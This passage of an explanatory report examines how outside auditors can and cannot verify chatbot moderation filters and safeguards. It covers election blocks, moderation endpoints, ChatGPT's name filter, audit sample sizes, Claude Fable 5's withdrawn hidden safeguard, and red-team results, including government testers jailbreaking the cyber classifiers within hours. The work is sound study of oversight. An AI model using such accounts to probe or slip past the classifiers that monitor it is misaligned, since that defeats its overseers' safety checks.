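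That result would fit an input check that reacts to particular words. However, rewording a question can also change the answer, so an output check might produce the same pattern. Romano and colleagues describe the mechanism both as an "input safeguard system" and as a layer that blocks the chatbot's output. Their tests show that Copilot had a separate block, but not when it ran.

### How did the results compare with the vendors' promises?

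The blocks existed partly because of an earlier audit. In spring 2024, AI Forensics and the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur found that Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT would recommend disinformation when asked for campaign strategies. After Nieuwsuur contacted the companies, Microsoft and Google promised to tighten their safeguards, while OpenAI didn't comment. Gemini refused all ten of the original prompts in late April, and Microsoft added a similar block to Copilot in May.

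Google's change blocked election questions almost everywhere in the web version but didn't extend to its API. On 11 July, the researchers sent the ten English prompts to three Gemini models and eight OpenAI models through the companies' APIs, and none of the 110 replies was a refusal. A developer who tested only the API would have wrongly concluded that Google had no election block.

Microsoft's safeguard was much less consistent, and it changed over time. When the researchers repeated the 50 European questions about three months later in English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian, the block rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* reports a drop to roughly 30% in all four languages, but Dutch and Romanian had already been below 30% in July, so the clear change was in English and Polish.

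The researchers ran the July test automatically and the later one by hand, which might explain a small difference but hardly a fall of 60 points. Microsoft may have relaxed the block on purpose, since the European election was over by then. The researchers noticed the change by chance and found little public explanation of it. An auditor who tested Copilot only in July, or only in October, would have missed the change.

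The audit could show how widely each safeguard applied, but not whether either company had missed a target, because neither had promised a particular block rate. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studied chatbots during three German state elections, reports that its work led to substantially more reliable safeguards against election misinformation on Copilot in German. The AI Forensics retest left German out, so it doesn't contradict this report.

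In October 2024, OpenAI made claims about protecting elections in a report on influence operations. AI Forensics' *Searching for Moderation* tested ChatGPT's new search feature against those claims and found that it moderated election content inconsistently from one run to the next. More recent work, such as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), examines the answers themselves, including their accuracy, sources and differences between languages.

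### Changing the country as well as the language

In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger audit, collecting over 700,000 replies from 15 models to 1,118 sensitive questions and statements in 13 languages. They sent requests to the hosted models through servers in 12 countries to vary the location. They counted outright refusals as "hard" moderation and evasive, incomplete or misleading answers as "soft" moderation.

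Requests from Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, 33.0%, against an average of 29.8%. But OpenAI's and Google's models weren't available there, so the Russian figure comes from a different mix of models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest moderation rate in the study. Comparing countries within one model avoids this problem. For statements about German politics sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the moderation rate was over 50% from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil.

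The study's results also depend heavily on how a refusal is defined. The researchers' own classifier labelled 53.92% of replies as soft moderation, while Gemini and ChatGPT classified 15.72% and 16.68% of the same replies that way. In one disputed case, a model responded to a hateful remark about gay people by disagreeing and defending equal respect. The researchers counted this as soft moderation because the model hadn't engaged on the user's terms, but an auditor looking for filters would probably not count it.

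The researchers' most useful comparison for finding a filter used DeepSeek V3, whose weights anyone can download. They ran one copy on their own server, where DeepSeek couldn't add a filter, and also used the company's API. Outright refusals were slightly rarer through the API, at 3.5% against 4%. They should have been more common there if a separate filter had blocked many of these questions. Soft moderation was more common through the API, at 26.8% against 23.2%, although the paper's abstract and conclusion reverse the direction. Different server settings could explain a gap of that size.

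Lipphardt and colleagues found that moderated replies arrived faster, with a median of 3.29 seconds, compared with 6.00 for other replies. They suggest that an early filter may be responsible. The timing adds little evidence of a filter, however, because the median moderated reply was also 56% shorter, and a model needs less time to write a shorter text. They did not repeat their queries, so they cannot tell whether a question is always blocked or only occasionally refused.

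### Testing a moderation endpoint directly

An auditor can avoid some of this ambiguity by testing a public moderation endpoint, which returns a score rather than a chatbot's reply.

In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint with television scripts. They collected synopses of 1,392 episodes from the first seasons of 100 popular American shows and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write scripts from them. They then submitted those scripts to the endpoint, along with real scripts from 81 of the shows.

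| Text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Scripts by GPT-3.5 | 18.6% |
| Scripts by GPT-4 | 17.2% |
| Real scripts | 69% |
| Real scripts from shows rated TV-14 | 71% |
| Real scripts from shows rated TV-PG | 50% |

Many of the flags were for violence. The real scripts' length may partly explain why they were flagged more often, since longer scripts give the endpoint more scenes to flag. Mahomed and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT would block much of the content of popular television shows. That goes further than their measurements, because the endpoint only flags text, and ChatGPT didn't hide everything the endpoint flagged.

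In tests during the second half of 2023, ChatGPT checked the prompt and the reply separately, and wrote a reply even when it had flagged the prompt. The reply appeared in full before its status changed, so the user could have read it before the check took effect. It then stayed as it was, turned orange with a warning, or vanished behind a red notice. These results agree with the network traffic that a hobbyist recorded the same year.

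*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) compared five commercial services, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Google's sister company Jigsaw, using over five million queries drawn from four datasets of hateful and harmless text. All five services missed a lot of hate speech that used coded language instead of slurs, and wrongly flagged replies that argued against hatred. They often relied on words for a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

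The researchers in these audits know what they sent and how the service scored it, so they can measure errors precisely. Applying the results to a chat app is harder. Hartmann and colleagues describe OpenAI's endpoint as the hate-speech filter for ChatGPT, but ChatGPT uses an internal version, which may behave differently. OpenAI has also replaced the endpoint's model since Mahomed and colleagues tested it, so the television results are now mainly of historical interest.

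### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users found that they couldn't get ChatGPT to answer "Who is David Mayer?" According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it stopped partway through its answer, removed the text and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response." Other users got the same result, then found more names that caused it. Willison's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* lists six, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had made false claims. Several of the others had also complained of defamation.

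A fixed rule was likely, because different people got the same error for the same few names, while the model could discuss other people normally. The error occurred in the ChatGPT apps but not in the API, which suggests that it came from the app's extra layers and not from the model's training.

OpenAI confirmed part of this in a statement to The Guardian, quoted in another AI Incident Database report. It said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged David Mayer's name and "prevented it from appearing in responses". OpenAI fixed that name within days, but the other names still stopped the chatbot, according to a further report in the database. OpenAI wouldn't comment on individual cases and said only that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy.

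The visible behaviour and OpenAI's statement both suggest that a check ran on ChatGPT's reply as it streamed. In 2023, by contrast, a reply appeared in full before a check took effect. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the chat ended immediately if the name appeared anywhere in the prompt. This could indicate an input check, but an output check could also have acted almost at once, because a model often repeats a name in the first few words of its answer.

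### When ChatGPT changed models

ChatGPT users noticed the safety router in September 2025, and OpenAI then confirmed it. Unlike the name filter, it acted on the user's message or the earlier conversation before the reply began, and the user got an answer instead of an error.

The router worked message by message, which complicates behavioural audits. Suppose an auditor asks an emotional question 20 times in new chats and 20 times at the end of a long conversation, and gets more refusals in the second set. The longer conversation might have made the original model more cautious, or the router might have passed the question to a stricter model. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor has to record which model wrote each reply. The auditor could at least ask ChatGPT to name the active model after each answer.

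### How many questions does an audit need?

The election blocks and the name filter were easy to find because they acted on a large share of the relevant questions. Blocks on ordinary requests are much rarer. If a system flags each request with probability p, the chance that an auditor sees no flags in n requests is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Take the rate of 0.05% from Anthropic's test on real Claude traffic. For a 95% chance of at least one flag, the chance of seeing none has to fall to 5%:

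n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 5,990

So the auditor needs about 6,000 requests. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the rate, and 3 ÷ 0.0005 is also 6,000. Smaller audits will usually find nothing:

| Ordinary requests sent | Chance of seeing at least one flag |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 6,000 | 95% |

An auditor who sends 500 requests and sees no flags can rule out a flag rate above about 0.6%, but the actual rate could be 0.05% or zero. The service might have an active filter that the audit never triggered.

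Small audits can also make rare blocks look common. If an assistant blocks 0.05% of ordinary requests and 100 people each send 200, about ten of them will see a block. Each of those ten will calculate a rate of at least 0.5%, ten times the true rate. If only they post their results, readers will greatly overestimate how often blocks happen, even though every report is accurate.

Even 6,000 requests give only a rough estimate of a filter's flag rate. If the true rate is 0.05%, an auditor would expect three flags, but a count of three fits any true rate from about 0.01% to 0.15%. Comparing two conditions takes many more requests. If a filter flags 0.1% of requests in Polish and 0.05% in English, an auditor would need about 47,000 requests in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

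Measuring how often ordinary users get blocked requires different requests, chosen to resemble ordinary use. Repeating one question measures only how consistently the system treats that question. If an input filter gives a question about bleach the same score every time, sending it 6,000 times produces the same filter result 6,000 times.

With enough attempts, at least one flag becomes almost inevitable. Mahomed and colleagues report that 96% of the shows had at least one GPT-3.5 script flagged, but they generated about 66 such scripts per show. If each script had an independent 18.6% chance of being flagged, practically every show would have had at least one flag. The rate per script is therefore a better guide to what a user would experience.

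A large audit can also change what it measures. An account that sends thousands of requests may reach usage limits, and the vendor may apply stricter checks to it if many of the requests are sensitive. Spreading the requests over several accounts would reduce that risk, but the accounts could have different histories and different thresholds. The auditor would have to send the same questions from each account, in random order, to find out whether the account affected the results.

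## What can only be checked from inside?

Suppose the student asks the bleach question and gets a good answer. A check may have scored the question and passed it, or no check may have run, and the text, traffic and delay can be the same in both cases. If a request is blocked, outside testers can establish that the vendor has a check, but they can't establish that it covers every request.

Collecting more data doesn't remove this limit. Suppose a vendor checks a randomly chosen share of its traffic, c, and the filter flags a share, f, of what it checks. An outsider sees only the product:

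observed block rate = c × f

A rate of 0.05% could equally come from a vendor that checks every request with a filter that flags 0.05% of them, or from one that checks half its requests with a filter that flags 0.1%. Another million requests would measure the overall rate more precisely, but wouldn't separate the share of requests checked from the share of those that the filter flags.

A classifier can also have no visible effect on a large test. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, has the same weights as Claude Fable 5 but lacks Fable's extra safeguards. For its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic sent both versions harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Mythos 5 responded safely to 97.09% and Fable 5 to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. Someone who saw only these numbers would have no reason to think that either model had an extra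 classifier.

Anthropic also says in the card that, to prevent harmful hacking, a probe that reads Fable 5's activations is "screening all traffic" and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. This is more specific than Anthropic's help pages, and it confirms that a two-stage design like the one in its published research is live for cybersecurity. But outsiders could not confirm that the probe screens all traffic by sending the model questions, however many it answered.

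Anthropic can test coverage much more directly, using tasks that ought to trigger the filter. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flags came after 27 turns on average, so a shorter test might have ended before any appeared. An outsider couldn't tell whether the other three attempts went unchecked or received low scores, but Anthropic could look up the scores.

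For everyday traffic, an inside auditor could compare the server's log of delivered replies with the classifier's log of scores. In an invented example, if the server delivered 1,000,000 replies and the classifier recorded 999,200 scores, 800 replies need an explanation. Offline review is even harder to confirm from outside, because it leaves no trace in the reply. A warning email or a ban shows that the vendor reviewed something, but a user who hears nothing can't tell whether a person or program reviewed the conversation.

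### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

A safeguard can also act without the user noticing. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with classifiers that visibly passed some requests to a weaker model. In the original system card, which ran to 319 pages, it described a different safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the passage. These safeguards "will not be visible to the user", Anthropic wrote, and Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. They would instead limit its effectiveness through methods such as:

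- prompt modification, which changes the text that the model reads
- steering vectors, which add a chosen pattern of numbers to the model's activations while it works
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights to change the model's behaviour

All three change the reply without stopping it. A developer whose request triggered the safeguard would presumably have received ordinary text with an ordinary stop reason, but the text would have been less useful. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

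Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company then apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, with flagged requests falling back openly to Claude Opus 4.8.

On 11 June, Anthropic revised the card and replaced the original passage. The changelog records the change, and a section on the model's welfare still describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". According to that section, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but the version Anthropic launched didn't increase apparent distress. Readers who want the original wording now need an archived copy or an article that quoted it.

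### Why Anthropic hid it

Anthropic restricted this work because it feared speeding up other developers whose safeguards might not match the risks of their models. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore the ban.

Anthropic gave a technical reason for the secrecy in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time, while a hidden safeguard could be ready sooner and be narrower, with very few false positives. thezvi explains that a visible downgrade lets an attacker see exactly which requests trigger the classifier, so the vendor has to block a wider range of requests to compensate.

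Anthropic warned that the visible version would produce more false positives, and it seems to have done so. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reported being downgraded to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

The essay's main objection is that users can't report a mistaken flag they don't know about, so Anthropic would lose both the information and much of the incentive to improve the classifier. The safeguard could also become broader without anyone outside the company being sure of it. The essay also raises the question of why, if hidden safeguards resist attack better, Anthropic didn't hide its cybersecurity safeguards, where the danger seems greater.

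Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he couldn't trust the model in his own field. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier there, as it had in other fields. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who thought the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

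thezvi accepts Anthropic's right to restrict the work but thinks that secrecy defeated its own purpose. If 3% of requests come from people who worry about hidden interference, that does more damage than a visible downgrade in 0.3% of cases. I find no measurement behind either percentage, so the argument rests on how users reacted.

### Did anybody measure it?

The early accounts suggest people learned of the safeguard by reading about it. Goldman traces the backlash to a paragraph in the system card. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with highlighting it. Lambert and the LessWrong essay also relied on the card's text.

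Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* gives a different account: researchers noticed that Fable 5 was quietly sending requests to a lesser model, which Anthropic hadn't documented. The original card contradicts both points, since Anthropic disclosed the safeguard there and ruled out switching models. Engadget doesn't describe any measurement. thezvi mentions confident claims on Twitter that the safeguard affected far more than 0.03% of traffic, but gives no data for them either.

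Anthropic's launch post listed only the visible safeguards, according to the LessWrong essay, so it would not have alerted readers to the hidden one. Interconnects quotes the post as saying that in sessions without a fallback, Fable 5's performance was "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5". That was presumably wrong for the few sessions that the hidden safeguard affected.

Measuring the effect would have been difficult. At a rate of 0.03%, an auditor would need about 10,000 ordinary requests for a 95% chance of triggering the safeguard once, and nothing in the responses would show which one was affected. An auditor who asked only about training language models would trigger it more often, but would still need an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. One commenter on the LessWrong essay expected a well-resourced state to learn the pattern within hours, while another doubted that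 somebody who had never seen the model's full-strength answers could recognise the weakened ones.

In another of Anthropic's tests, on a set of coding tasks called Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 445 trials each. A safeguard had switched Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its trials. If those switches had been silent, an auditor would have seen only the 3.7-point gap. By a rough calculation that treats the trials as independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. So even with access to both versions, an auditor could have missed an intervention that affected a fifth of Fable 5's trials.

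Because the switches were visible, outside testers could count them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the answers from Opus and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks that make up Agents' Last Exam. The switch appeared in a separate log event, not in the response, so testers who saved only the responses would have missed it.

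### What a government institute can test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had access to both versions of the model. It tested early versions of Mythos 5, without Fable's safeguards, on simulated computer networks. The model completed an entire attack on one of the networks in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI also tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within hours, its testers got answers to single harmful questions. After about two more days, they sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably complete long tasks.

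This is good evidence that the launch version had working safeguards and that determined experts could get past some of them. AISI used different tasks and different versions, so it isn't a controlled comparison of the same model with its classifiers on and off. AISI also warned that these were interim results from a short testing period, and that the time its testers needed doesn't measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

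AISI tested the system that Anthropic gave it, so its tests can't show whether the same safeguards ran on every customer's request a month later. Anthropic also published the findings in its own card.

### What outside evaluators found

Anthropic also hired companies to attack the safeguards, and offered rewards for successful attacks. It built the test from tasks that its older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed one, the cause was more likely a refusal or block than a lack of ability.

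| Tester | System tested | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two attacks that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack to the launch version | One Firefox task, and several simpler ones |
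| 10a Labs | Fable-style safeguards | About 20 hours | No successful attacks |
| Unnamed partner | Final version for Fable 5 | 30 publicly known attack methods | No harmful single requests answered |

The last result looks inconsistent with AISI's success within hours, but the partner probably tried published attacks, while AISI developed its own. A zero in a table like this covers only the attacks the testers tried.

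Anthropic also acknowledges that participants in the bounty couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. It says the classifiers on Opus 4.8 were similar to Fable's but not identical, because each model needs its own probe. These tests also measure how well a safeguard resists attack, not whether it reads every message. A filter that skipped one request in a hundred could still do well, because it would usually screen a later step of a long attack.

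The vendor can tell outside evaluators what it switched on, which gives them an advantage over ordinary users. But the vendor also chooses the evaluators and sets the conditions, and in this case it published the summary.

### Court records

A lawsuit can reveal evidence that a vendor hasn't published. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that OpenAI never ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

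OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. In its reply that November, it argued that he had broken its terms of use and got around its protective measures. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

If the parents' allegations are right, ChatGPT's moderation could detect a serious risk repeatedly without stopping the conversation. But the scores alone don't establish when a classifier produced them, because anyone with a saved conversation can send it to OpenAI's public moderation endpoint later. To establish what OpenAI's systems did at the time, a court would need OpenAI's own logs, with dates and the action that followed each flag.

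Even complete logs would cover only one person's account and an older version of ChatGPT. Courts can also seal records that contain private conversations or trade secrets, so the parties may see evidence that the public never does.

### Who can demand evidence?

The European Commission has the broadest relevant powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that run chat assistants. It can require a provider to hand over documents and information. If those aren't enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its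 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

With these powers, the Commission could ask for records that an outside auditor lacks, such as classifier logs and the settings for each product. But the rules concern the model and its risks, and don't require a vendor to screen every chat message. A provider might therefore dispute a request for an ordinary hate-speech filter's logs more easily than a request for evidence about safeguards against biological weapons. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so it could investigate and settle a question without publishing the answer.

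The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions without first suing them. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The companies write the answers themselves, so the agency then has to verify them.

The AI Act doesn't require regular outside audits of a chat assistant's filters. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions, but companies choose whether to sign it. The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits, but only for very large platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated. California's law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025, requires the operators themselves to report annually on how they handle suicidal users, starting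 in July 2027.

### Could a chip prove that a filter ran?

Hardware attestation could give users some of this evidence directly. It relies on a processor that can report which software it has loaded. Applied to a moderation filter, it might work like this:

1. The server loads a program that contains the filter, including its weights and threshold, and the processor computes a hash of everything it has loaded.
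2. The student's app sends a random number, so that the server can't reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs a report with a secret key that its manufacturer can vouch for.
4. The app checks the signature and compares the hash with a published one. It then encrypts the bleach question so that only the approved program can read it.

The report contains three things:

report = sign(hash of the program, random number, encryption key)

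The student's app could then verify that the question went to a particular program. Suppose independent experts have inspected that program and confirmed that no reply can leave it without passing the filter. An ordinary answer about bleach would then be evidence that the filter had run, which an outside test can't provide.

Someone has to inspect the program itself, because a hash identifies a program without showing what it does. Vendors are unlikely to publish their classifiers, since attackers could test their methods on them. A trusted auditor could inspect the program privately and publish only the hash, but would have to repeat the inspection whenever the vendor changed a threshold.

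Even then, the student wouldn't know whether the filter is accurate. If its threshold depends on the account's history, the hash doesn't show which threshold applied to this student. A report from one server doesn't cover offline review on another. The student also has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers with physical access to such processors have broken their protections. The vendor whose claim the student wants to check may control the building where the server stands, which would give it that access.

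A zero-knowledge proof would rely on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The vendor would commit to a fixed classifier without revealing it, then prove that this classifier produced a given score. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. zkLLM, a research system from 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. A linear probe needs far less computation, but its input is the main model's activations, so the vendor would also have to prove that those were genuine.

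Apple already uses attestation for the servers that handle some of its AI features. An iPhone sends a request only to a server whose signed report shows that its software appears in a public log, which researchers can inspect. Apple designed this system to protect privacy, and it doesn't certify that a moderation filter checked the request. OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention such a report in the guides that describe ChatGPT's and Claude's checks.
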